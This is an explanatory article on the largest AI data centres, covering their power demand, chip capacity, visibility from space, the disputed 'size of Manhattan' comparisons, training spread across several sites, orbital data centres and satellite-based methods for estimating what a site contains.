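# AI data centres large enough to be seen from space: power demand, safety and regulation

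## What are these data centres, and can they really be seen from space?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, that houses the computers companies use to build and run artificial intelligence, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. During the 2020s the largest grew from single warehouses into campuses that cover several square kilometres and need about as much electricity as a large city. They are now the subject of disputes over power bills, air pollution, water and farmland. They also interest people who worry about AI itself, because the most capable models (called frontier models) come from a fairly small number of these sites, and a government that wanted to restrain AI development could start by locating them.

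### Chips, watts and FLOP

Data centres are older than the AI boom. They hold company records, websites and email, and Fortune (2026) puts a typical one from before the boom at 100,000 to 300,000 square feet (roughly 9,000 to 28,000 square metres) in a single building. An AI data centre differs mainly in its chips. AI models work almost entirely by multiplying and adding long tables of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for video games, do many of these calculations at once. Nvidia sells most GPUs. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart), share an owner or operator and run AI chips. One entry in the database may therefore cover several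 buildings.

The chips do two jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its data well. A large model has hundreds of billions of these numbers or more, and training it can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference runs the finished model for users, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. The same data centre can do either job.

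Owners usually give the size of a site in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Epoch AI compares 50 MW to a small city such as Albany, New York, and 1,000 MW to San Diego. A site's size can be given as IT power, which is the capacity that the computing hardware needs, or as total capacity, which also includes other needs, chiefly cooling. The ratio of total capacity to IT power is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). The 96 data centres in the database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total capacity, a PUE of about 1.3. Capacity is a maximum, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of it because machines stand idle or go down for maintenance.

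Confusing IT power with the power used by the whole site can throw a comparison off by a gigawatt or more. Meta is building a site called Hyperion in rural Louisiana. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts its planned size at 5 GW of IT capacity. The Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026) equates five gigawatts with the consumption of roughly 4 million average American homes. If the 5 GW does refer to IT power alone, and overhead adds the usual 20 to 50%, the whole site would need 6 to 7.5 GW.

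A data centre's power use is measured in watts, and its computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Nvidia's H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 of these per second (written FLOP/s) at the precision common in training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 at full speed 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, though real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

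Data centres use different chips, so analysts compare them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing capacity. The conversion matters because newer chips do more work per watt. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has slightly more IT power than Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,037 MW compared with 946 MW), but Epoch AI estimates its capacity at only 818,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million for Colossus 2.

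### What an eye or a camera would pick out

None of those units shows how much land a site covers. Epoch AI measured that area for three well-known campuses: Colossus 1 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's AI company; the Abilene, Texas, site that Oracle operates for OpenAI as part of the Stargate project; and Hyperion. Builders clear land before construction, and the edge of the cleared ground is usually easy to see in satellite images. The analysts traced that edge by hand in a free online viewer that calculates the area inside the outline. They then checked older images to confirm which land the builders had cleared just before construction.

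| Site | Whole site (sq km) | Side of a square of that area | Angle from 400 km up | 10 m pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older data centre, 300,000 sq ft | 0.028 | 170 m | 1.4 arcminutes | 280 |
| Colossus 1 | 0.39 | 620 m | 5 arcminutes | 3,900 |
| Stargate Abilene | 3.5 | 1.9 km | 16 arcminutes | 35,000 |
| Hyperion | 11 | 3.3 km | 29 arcminutes | 110,000 |

Public records match these areas reasonably well. A property-news company reports 875 acres (3.5 square kilometres) at Abilene. A construction firm gives Hyperion's dimensions as five miles by one, and Epoch AI's figure is slightly smaller because the site is missing a piece of that rectangle at its western edge. The outlines do not follow property lines. They include neighbouring substations but exclude power plants further away. Most of the enclosed land is not occupied by computer halls. The eight halls planned for Abilene make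 up about a tenth of the campus, and the main building of Colossus 1 takes up less than a fifth of its site.

All three AI campuses are easily large enough for an astronaut with normal sight to make out from the International Space Station, which orbits at about 400 kilometres. A person with normal sight can separate two points about one arcminute apart, which is a sixtieth of a degree, or 0.00029 radians. Multiplying that angle by the height of the orbit gives a distance on the ground of roughly 116 metres. An older data centre at the small end of the range, 100,000 square feet, would be a square 96 metres on a side and would fall below this limit. A square of Hyperion's area would look nearly as wide from the station as the full Moon does from the ground. The real site is a long strip, so its long side would look more than twice as wide as the Moon.

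That calculation assumes clear air, a site straight below and decent contrast between roofs, bare soil and the surrounding fields. The result also depends on how high the viewer is. At 36,000 kilometres, where communications satellites orbit, the same eye could separate points only if they were at least about 10 kilometres apart. Hyperion, about 8 kilometres long, would be a dot at best, and from the Moon all of Manhattan would be too small to make out.

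In practice, people view these sites from space through satellite images. The measurements here come from images taken by the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph the Earth's land in visible light and are free to download. Each pixel is 10 metres on a side and covers 100 square metres, so Colossus 1 fills about 3,900 pixels and Hyperion about 110,000, more than enough to trace their outlines. Commercial satellites take much sharper pictures. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an article on neonvagabond.xyz, includes one of Abilene captioned "OpenAI's Stargate project seen from space", in which the tiny dots at the top are construction workers' cars. A car is about five metres long, so it would fill only a fraction of a Sentinel-2 pixel, and the astronaut would need eyesight more than twenty times better than normal to make it out.

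### The size of Manhattan

A comparison with Manhattan did the most to shape the public's idea of how large these sites are. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced on the social network Threads that the company would build several data centres of more than a gigawatt. According to New India Abroad, which quoted the post, he named two, Prometheus and Hyperion, and said Meta was building more "titan clusters". He wrote that one of these alone, which he did not identify, "covers a significant part of the footprint of Manhattan".

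Others soon dropped the qualification. Semafor's *Meta plans data centers the size of cities* (2025) kept his wording in the text but not in the title. In *Meta plans data center the size of Manhattan*, Walter-Warner applied the comparison to Hyperion and wrote that it should be large enough to cover most of the island. That August, President Trump held up a graphic at a cabinet meeting, a gift from Zuckerberg, that showed the outline of the Louisiana site over a map of Manhattan. In the transcript, The American Presidency Project's *Remarks During a Cabinet Meeting and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he first calls it "the size of Manhattan", then "a big part of Manhattan", and then says "I think they say 81%". He told the story again at Davos in January 2026, saying that the plant "literally covered most of the island".

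By March the comparison had appeared in a draft law. US senator Bernie Sanders's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction of new AI data centres, and one of the findings it proposes for Congress to adopt is that Zuckerberg's data centre in Louisiana "is the size of Manhattan". The president, who wants more of these sites, had used the same comparison. Even the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an article about using satellites to check companies' claims, describes a planned one-gigawatt site as "almost the size of Manhattan".

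Manhattan has 22.7 square miles (58.8 square kilometres) of land, according to Census Reporter's *New York County, NY*. Hyperion's size relative to Manhattan depends on whether one counts land or buildings, and on the date, because the site has grown. The Office of the Governor of Louisiana's *Landry Says Investment ‘A Game Changer for Our State’* announced 4 million square feet of buildings on 2,250 acres. Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, reported that Meta had since bought about 1,400 adjacent acres. She cited half a dozen people at companies working on or around the site, as well as utility markings and heavy equipment she saw on the land. The assessor's office still listed the parcel under its previous owner, and Meta declined to comment. In July 2026 Meta announced the 5 GW expansion, with nearly 10 million square feet of buildings.

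| What one counts at Hyperion | Area (sq km) | Share of Manhattan's land |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, original plan | 0.37 | 0.6% |
| Buildings, after the July 2026 expansion | 0.93 | 1.6% |
| Original 2,250 acres | 9.1 | 15% |
| Cleared land as Epoch AI traced it | 11 | 19% |
| Original site plus the 1,400 acres | 14.8 | 25% |
| Trump's figure | 47.6 | 81% |

If Zuckerberg meant Hyperion, his own words are defensible, since a fifth or a quarter of Manhattan is arguably a significant part of it. The later versions of the claim are wrong, because Meta would need more than three times the land it has reportedly assembled there to reach 81%. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump says Mark Zuckerberg showed him a ‘Manhattan-sized’ AI data center*, noticed the mismatch and wondered whether the president had a much larger project in mind, but he had said plainly in August that the graphic showed the one in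 Louisiana. Her own check understated the site's relative size, because she compared the floor space of the buildings with the land area of the island. The site's shape may have made it look larger, since a strip five miles by one would run for more than a third of the length of Manhattan, which is 13 miles long and 2.3 wide. The picture kept circulating, and Fortune (2026) still used a photograph of Trump with the graphic to illustrate its report on the July expansion.

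A plan in Utah caused similar confusion. The Stratos project covers 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, and according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026), it was nearly three times the size of Manhattan before local protests led the developer to cut the plans in half. That comparison is correct for the project area, which at 162 square kilometres is 2.8 times the size of Manhattan, but not for the data centre. The Office of the Governor of Utah's *FAQ on Stratos Project* says the data centre will occupy a fraction of the area and most of the rest will stay undeveloped, with cattle grazing on much of it. Dezeen's *Stratos Hyperscale Data Center by Gensler* describes 60 data centres on an initial 10,000 acres, which would still be about 70% of the size of Manhattan and far more land than Hyperion has. It is uncertain whether anyone will build on that scale, since the state's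 approval in spring 2026 only created the project area and left the permits for later.

### What visibility is evidence of

The visibility of these sites also matters in arguments about AI safety, because it could help governments halt AI development worldwide. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A page on its website, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, says that large data centres and their power infrastructure are so massive that satellites can identify them. It concludes that governments could probably find most of those in operation today, at home or abroad, and with them the majority of high-end AI chips, though it concedes that public knowledge is limited. A data centre could be built inside a mountain, like the United States' Cheyenne Mountain command centre,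 but the page argues that its supporting infrastructure would still be difficult to hide.

That reply seems right for the largest sites. A data centre with a gigawatt of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 has to bring in or generate 1.3 GW at full load, and nearly all of that leaves as heat, whatever covers the building. The argument is weaker for smaller sites. A few thousand chips fit in an ordinary warehouse, which may look like any other warehouse in a satellite image.

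Being visible from orbit is also not a sign of danger, since plenty of harmless things are as large. The airport at New Orleans covers around 1,500 acres, more than Stargate Abilene, and an astronaut could pick it out more easily. A data centre might be dangerous because of the model inside and what people do with it, neither of which changes the outline of the cleared land. Before Meta arrived, Hyperion's first 2,250 acres were farmland known as Franklin Farm, and they took up the same area in satellite images.

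## How large have the sites become, and why are so many chips put in one place?

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first by IT power among AI data centres in operation as of 6 November 2026. Colossus 2 is first among them in Epoch AI's ranking by computing capacity. Four sites are in the top five of both rankings.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
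|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The two rankings differ because New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, while Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300, which do about 50% more computing per watt. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which Epoch AI counts as 300,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents with about 440,000 chips, the total of the figures that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes from the owner's stock-market filing. Amazon's disadvantage should shrink, since Epoch AI expects the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle to hold the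 newer Trainium3, at roughly 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

Both leads are small enough that the rankings could be wrong. New Carlisle leads in IT power by only 10%, and Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Colossus 2 leads Abilene in computing capacity by a similar margin.

### The record and the plans

In August 2024 the largest known site was a Google data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, with computing power equal to 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 1 passed it the next month with the equivalent of 100,000 and doubled to 200,000 in February 2025. New Carlisle opened with 300,000 that June, and Fairwater Atlanta became the largest in October with 370,000. New Carlisle grew to 470,000 in December and 690,000 in March 2026, and Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million in June.

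Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the records up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. The curve is based on about ten points, all estimates. When the analysts varied the points at random 1,000 times, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. At least one point looks doubtful, because the trend data list Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, yet Prometheus is missing from the November top five, where the fifth-largest site has only 637,000. Epoch AI has presumably lowered its estimate since.

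Part of the growth in computing capacity comes from better chips. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s. Since then, the number of chips at the largest site has risen a little over fourfold, while computing capacity has risen elevenfold. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 holds only about a twentieth of that total.

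For sites under construction, a company's target can be far from what outsiders expect it to finish. Meta has announced 5 GW of IT capacity at Hyperion. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, shows nothing running there yet and projects 1,117 MW at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year later. These dates follow the power supply. The local utility expects two gas plants beside the campus by the end of 2028 and another nearby in 2029. The projection does not include the remaining 3 GW of Meta's target. It has also slipped since 6 November, when Epoch AI's ranking showed Hyperion finishing in 2028, with 1,632 MW.

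Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is first among the planned sites in that ranking. Its one working building has 369 MW of power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 737 MW when the second building opens in early 2027, and 2,263 MW and 4.5 million H100-equivalents in May 2028, after nine more buildings open. The later buildings would have more than twice as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as Colossus 2 does today. After Fairwater and Hyperion, the largest projections are 1,925 MW at New Carlisle and 1,750 MW at a Stargate site in New Mexico, both for 2028, and 1,531 MW at Colossus 2 in early 2027.

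Such projected dates have tended to be too early. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would have four buildings and reach 3.3 GW of total power by late 2027. The current projection is fairly close in size, at about 3 GW including cooling, but Microsoft has redesigned the site and the projected date is now more than half a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of total power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February. According to Epoch AI's later figures, New Carlisle did so in March and Colossus 2 in June.

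### Why training favours one site

Running a chatbot does not require a million chips in the same place. Training comes much closer to requiring it, because all the chips in a run work on one model and have to keep in step. The usual method repeats the same cycle, often more than a million times:

1. The company divides the model among a group of chips, because it is too large for the memory of one. Thousands of chips may hold a single copy, and a large run has many copies.
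2. Each copy takes its own share of a batch of text and predicts it piece by piece.
3. The chips compare the predictions with the real text and work backwards through the model to find how each of its numbers should change. The result is called the gradient.
4. The copies send one another their gradients and take the average.
5. Every copy makes the same change to its numbers, and the next batch begins.

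No copy can start the next batch until the average arrives, so one slow chip or cable delays all the others. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, describes how engineers limit the waiting. They ran a standard test on 8,192 GPUs in 128 racks (cabinets of closely wired chips), and each cycle took 1.27 seconds. A GPU could exchange 1,800 gigabytes a second with others in its rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second with GPUs in other racks.

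The engineers therefore kept the most urgent traffic, which runs between chips that share a copy of the model, inside racks. A model's layers are calculated in sequence. When several chips split one layer, they must swap results before any of them can start the next. When different chips hold successive layers, each has to wait for the one before. Gradients are less urgent because a chip can send the gradient for one layer while it is still calculating the others. With this arrangement, waiting for the network between racks took up only about 20 milliseconds of each cycle, or 1.6%.

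Long distances would delay the urgent traffic between chips too much. Light in a glass fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a message takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and the chips that share the work of each layer swap results once per layer on the way forward and once on the way back. If those chips were 1,000 kilometres apart, the 200 swaps would add a second to Microsoft's 1.27-second cycle, leaving the chips idle for nearly half the time. Exchanging gradients once at the end would add only hundredths of a second, provided the cable could carry the data quickly enough.

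The delay between GPUs grows with distance, even within a building. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that, compared with the delay within a rack, the delay was 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one building and sends only gradients between buildings.

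Keeping all the chips in step has another drawback. In ordinary training, one broken GPU stops the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and each restart took up to 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for useful work. They changed the system so that only the copy of the model with the broken chip drops out while the others continue, and useful time rose to 80%. Experiments with 256 GPUs indicated that this did little harm to the finished model. The change also makes it easier to spread a run over several sites, because copies that can continue without one another depend less on a perfect connection.

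Companies also have less technical reasons to prefer one campus. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* points out that several sites mean several sets of permits, local workforces and regulators, and that long cables add another possible point of failure. A single campus is also the safer choice if methods change, since a new technique might need more communication than distant sites can support, while anything that works across distant sites will also work on one.

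### Training across several sites

Large training runs have already outgrown single buildings. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) write in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. Only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings. They expect the next models to need millions of GPUs, more than the grid can power at one location, and are preparing to train models across regions more than 200 kilometres apart.

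Scarce power is the main reason to spread chips across several sites. Epoch AI quotes the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, as saying that some locations could readily supply a gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". A request to connect more than 200 MW to the grid takes over 55 months on average. Many gas plants are idle for most of the year, each with a few hundred megawatts to spare.

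Nvidia ran the clearest published test of long-distance training in 2025. Its engineers trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre in Chicago and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A message took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, yet the split run kept over 96% of the original speed. The engineers combined the gradients within each site first, so that less data had to cross the long link, and sent it in pieces while the chips went on calculating. The test used perhaps a thirtieth of the GPUs in Meta's largest runs, and the link might be harder to manage with more of them. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such difficulty. Data arriving over a long link can collide with local traffic at its destination,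 and the warning reaches the sender too late for it to slow down. In the paper's simulations, storing the overflow near the destination cut the time per cycle by up to 14%.

Epoch AI worked out what a far larger run would need. The authors took 10 GW of chips, spread them over 23 sites in the eastern United States with between 300 and 800 MW each, and joined the sites in a ring of 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times as much as the largest known run when they wrote. Whether it could work depends on a short calculation:

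- The model has 72 trillion numbers and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million cycles, so in 100 days each may take 4.8 seconds.
- A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.
- At 16 bits per number, the gradient comes to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) a second moves that in about 190 milliseconds.
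- The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the cycle, even if the chips do nothing else in the meantime.

Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, before counting the chips. The estimate assumes that each site already works well internally and does not quantify failures, which Meta's experience suggests is a serious omission. Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that the cost or speed of cables forces companies to build 10 GW in one place.

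The best way to divide training between clusters also depends on the model's design. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialised parts. Li and colleagues found that gradient traffic grows with the number of these parts. In a test of a 128-expert model on 128 H100s, with a narrow link between two clusters, splitting the model's layers between the clusters was 49% faster than keeping a full copy in each. For most other models, Li and colleagues recommend keeping a full copy in each cluster.

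Sites can also exchange results less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site train by itself for many cycles before the sites combine what they have learned. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports using a newer version to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, about what ordinary connections between data centres provide. Training ran more than 20 times faster than the conventional method would have over such links. In a test on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

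DiLoCo was less successful in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), which describes a small model trained on three separate supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the training time, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training at one site. Li and colleagues consider only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because anything else would make it harder for Meta's researchers to find out why a run had gone wrong. That difficulty is a strong reason for a company about to spend months on one model to avoid DiLoCo, even if the loss of quality is usually small.

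Some companies are already connecting their campuses. Google DeepMind has trained models across several, according to Epoch AI. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, is spread over three states. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one facility, and says the company laid 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work as one system, although the Wisconsin building did not start operating until April 2026. Epoch AI's analysis of the growth trend still describes multi-campus training clusters as uncommon and says that companies have shown them to work only below frontier scale.

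A growing part of the work has little need for a shared site. In inference, one user's answer does not depend on another's, so a company can run copies of a model wherever it has chips. Training now includes much inference too. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training chips adjust the model to favour what worked. The chips making the attempts can be elsewhere, as long as they receive the updated model from time to time. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system with the training chips in one data centre and the chips making the attempts in another. At first, every GPU in the second data centre waited 7.8 seconds for each update. When one pair of GPUs fetched the update and passed it to the others, that pair waited 2.5 seconds and the others less than half a second.

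Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest single campuses they can power, and to split training runs across sites when they want more than about 10 GW. The plans for Fairwater and Hyperion fit that forecast so far. A split run could still be conspicuous, because the smallest of the 23 sites in the 10 GW example would have 300 MW, not much less than Fairwater Wisconsin has today.

### Data centres in orbit

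Companies that struggle to get power on the ground could also look for it in space. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, calculates how far launch prices would have to fall for that extra energy to cover the cost of launch. Reaching orbit cost about $1,500 per kilogram at the time. At $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as a round-the-clock supply from an off-grid solar plant on Earth. At $100, the whole data centre would cost about the same as one on the ground, and at $50, the power would be cheaper than from any present source on Earth.

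The middle threshold, $100, matters most to a builder, and at that threshold orbit is only slightly cheaper. Forethought puts the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing at $35 billion in orbit, compared with $37.6 billion for a site on the grid and $36.8 billion for one with its own solar and gas plant. The orbital figure assumes equipment 17% lighter than on Earth. It also depends on how often chips fail, because nobody can replace them in orbit. At a failure rate of 9% a year, which Forethought bases on Meta's experience on the ground, 38% of the chips would have failed after five years. Cooling is less of an obstacle than critics have supposed, and in most of Forethought's scenarios it costs less than on Earth, although nobody has flown radiators of the kind and size it assumes.

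Launch prices depend almost entirely on Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing. If both stages flew ten times, launching 150 tonnes would cost about $14 million, or $93 per kilogram. When Forethought published in May 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but had not yet recovered an upper stage for another flight.

Even cheap launches would not make orbit suitable for training at first, because the satellites could not exchange data fast enough. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second. Google hopes to reach 1,000 to 2,000 by flying satellites within about a kilometre of one another, but in Microsoft's test each GPU had 800 gigabits a second for traffic between racks. DiLoCo does not obviously solve the problem, because it works over slow links between large groups of tightly connected chips, and a satellite of the kind now planned would carry only a few chips.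 Forethought therefore expects orbital data centres to be used only for inference, at least early on. Starcloud, a startup, wants to avoid the problem by docking 40 MW modules to a shared frame, which would require assembly in orbit on a scale nobody has tried.

So far the hardware in orbit is tiny compared with the plans. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100 in 2025, and the Chinese Three-Body Computing Constellation has run an Alibaba model on its 12 working satellites. Google announced its satellite project, Suncatcher, in November 2025. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. Elon Musk has predicted that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought thinks this could happen in three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but doubts that orbit will hold a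 meaningful share of the world's computing capacity before 2030 unless AI itself transforms the economy. In its slow scenario, about 4 GW is launched during 2031. In its fast one, up to 100 GW is in orbit by the end of 2030, which would take more than 10,000 launches in a year. When Forethought published, Starship was approved for 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

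## What can satellite images reveal about a site?

Owners of AI data centres seldom publish how much power their buildings use or what they contain, so outsiders have to estimate both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group makes these estimates for its public database from satellite images, permits, company statements and chip sales. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells access to a similar model. Satellite images are good evidence of where a site is, when its buildings go up and how much cooling equipment stands around them. They reveal little about which chips are inside and almost nothing about who is using them.

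### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then uses satellite images to find their exact locations. The New York Times, for example, alerted the group to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The analysts looked through images of Madison County until they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, where they recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, they also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

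From above, a data hall is a large box with a flat roof, and so is a warehouse. The analysts look for a combination of equipment around it:

- **Cooling units.** These are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. A modern AI data centre produces so much heat that the equipment rarely fits indoors.
- **Backup generators.** Most burn diesel. They stand in rows along the building and look like plain containers without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
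- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually an open grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

Lorries and loading bays around the edge of a building, with none of this equipment, suggest a warehouse, according to a study by the Federation of American Scientists. The federation doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from images alone, without some idea of where to look, because the buildings look too generic.

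Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, had more success with a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They treat 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, as roughly the size below which satellite detection is unreliable, but acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis.

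Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit near there. A 10 MW site can fit on about 2,000 square metres, or 20 pixels of a Sentinel-2 image, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to notice. A 1 MW site usually has an air-cooled chiller, which hospitals and hotels also have. A 100 kW data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

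A program that finds every data centre could still be of little use if it raised too many false alarms. If it searched a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check. By comparison, a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at only 335 to 1,325.

Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gave the figure as 15%. Sites missing from the database are not necessarily hidden, because it mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, favours large ones, and has covered the United States more thoroughly than other countries. Data centres below 100 MW are numerous and could together hold a lot of computing capacity.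 At least a fifth of the total is probably outside the database, since the upper end of the interval is 79%.

### Dating the construction

Once the analysts have located a site, they follow it through a series of images. Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and add roofs. To see smaller equipment, the analysts need commercial images. The fans on a large cooling tower can be 5.5 metres across, so a whole fan could fit inside one Sentinel-2 pixel. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide.

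Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how satellite images can be used to date a data centre's construction. Builders began clearing the land in Nebraska in November 2021, and three buildings are now running. The dates in the table are estimates, as are the figures for power and computing capacity.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | Main basis for the date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
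| 1 | April 2024 | Roof complete for six months | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | Roof complete for eight months, cooling towers just finished | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | Little work left in mid-May | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | Cleared land, and the time Building 3 took | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | Cleared land, and a six-month gap after Building 4 | 79 | 401,000 |

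The dates for finished buildings could easily be off by a month or two, because outsiders can't see when the chips start running. Epoch AI assumed that foundation work on Building 4 would start at the end of May 2026, although the land was still empty in the middle of that month. Any delay to Building 4 would also push back the projected date for Building 5.

Gaps between images add to the uncertainty. The Omaha record has five high-resolution images. Satellites could supply many more. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Vantor, one of Epoch AI's image suppliers, can photograph a high-priority place 15 times a day. Money is more likely to limit a small research group, since a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Cloud is also a problem in rainy regions.

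Satellite images occasionally contain direct evidence that a building is running. At Meta's site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, they showed cars parked at the entrances of two buildings and coloured smears on many of the cooling fans. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these as strong evidence that both buildings were in operation. The smears appear because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade is in a different place in the red, green and blue parts of the picture.

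### From fans to megawatts

The power a data centre uses becomes heat, which is removed by cooling equipment that is mostly outdoors and visible in satellite images. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the team often has little information about a site's power and finds cooling a useful way to estimate it. Computing capacity and cost can then be estimated from the power.

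Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. For a given type of unit, the model predicts how much heat it can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Two formulas turn that into power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead
- Total power = IT power × peak PUE

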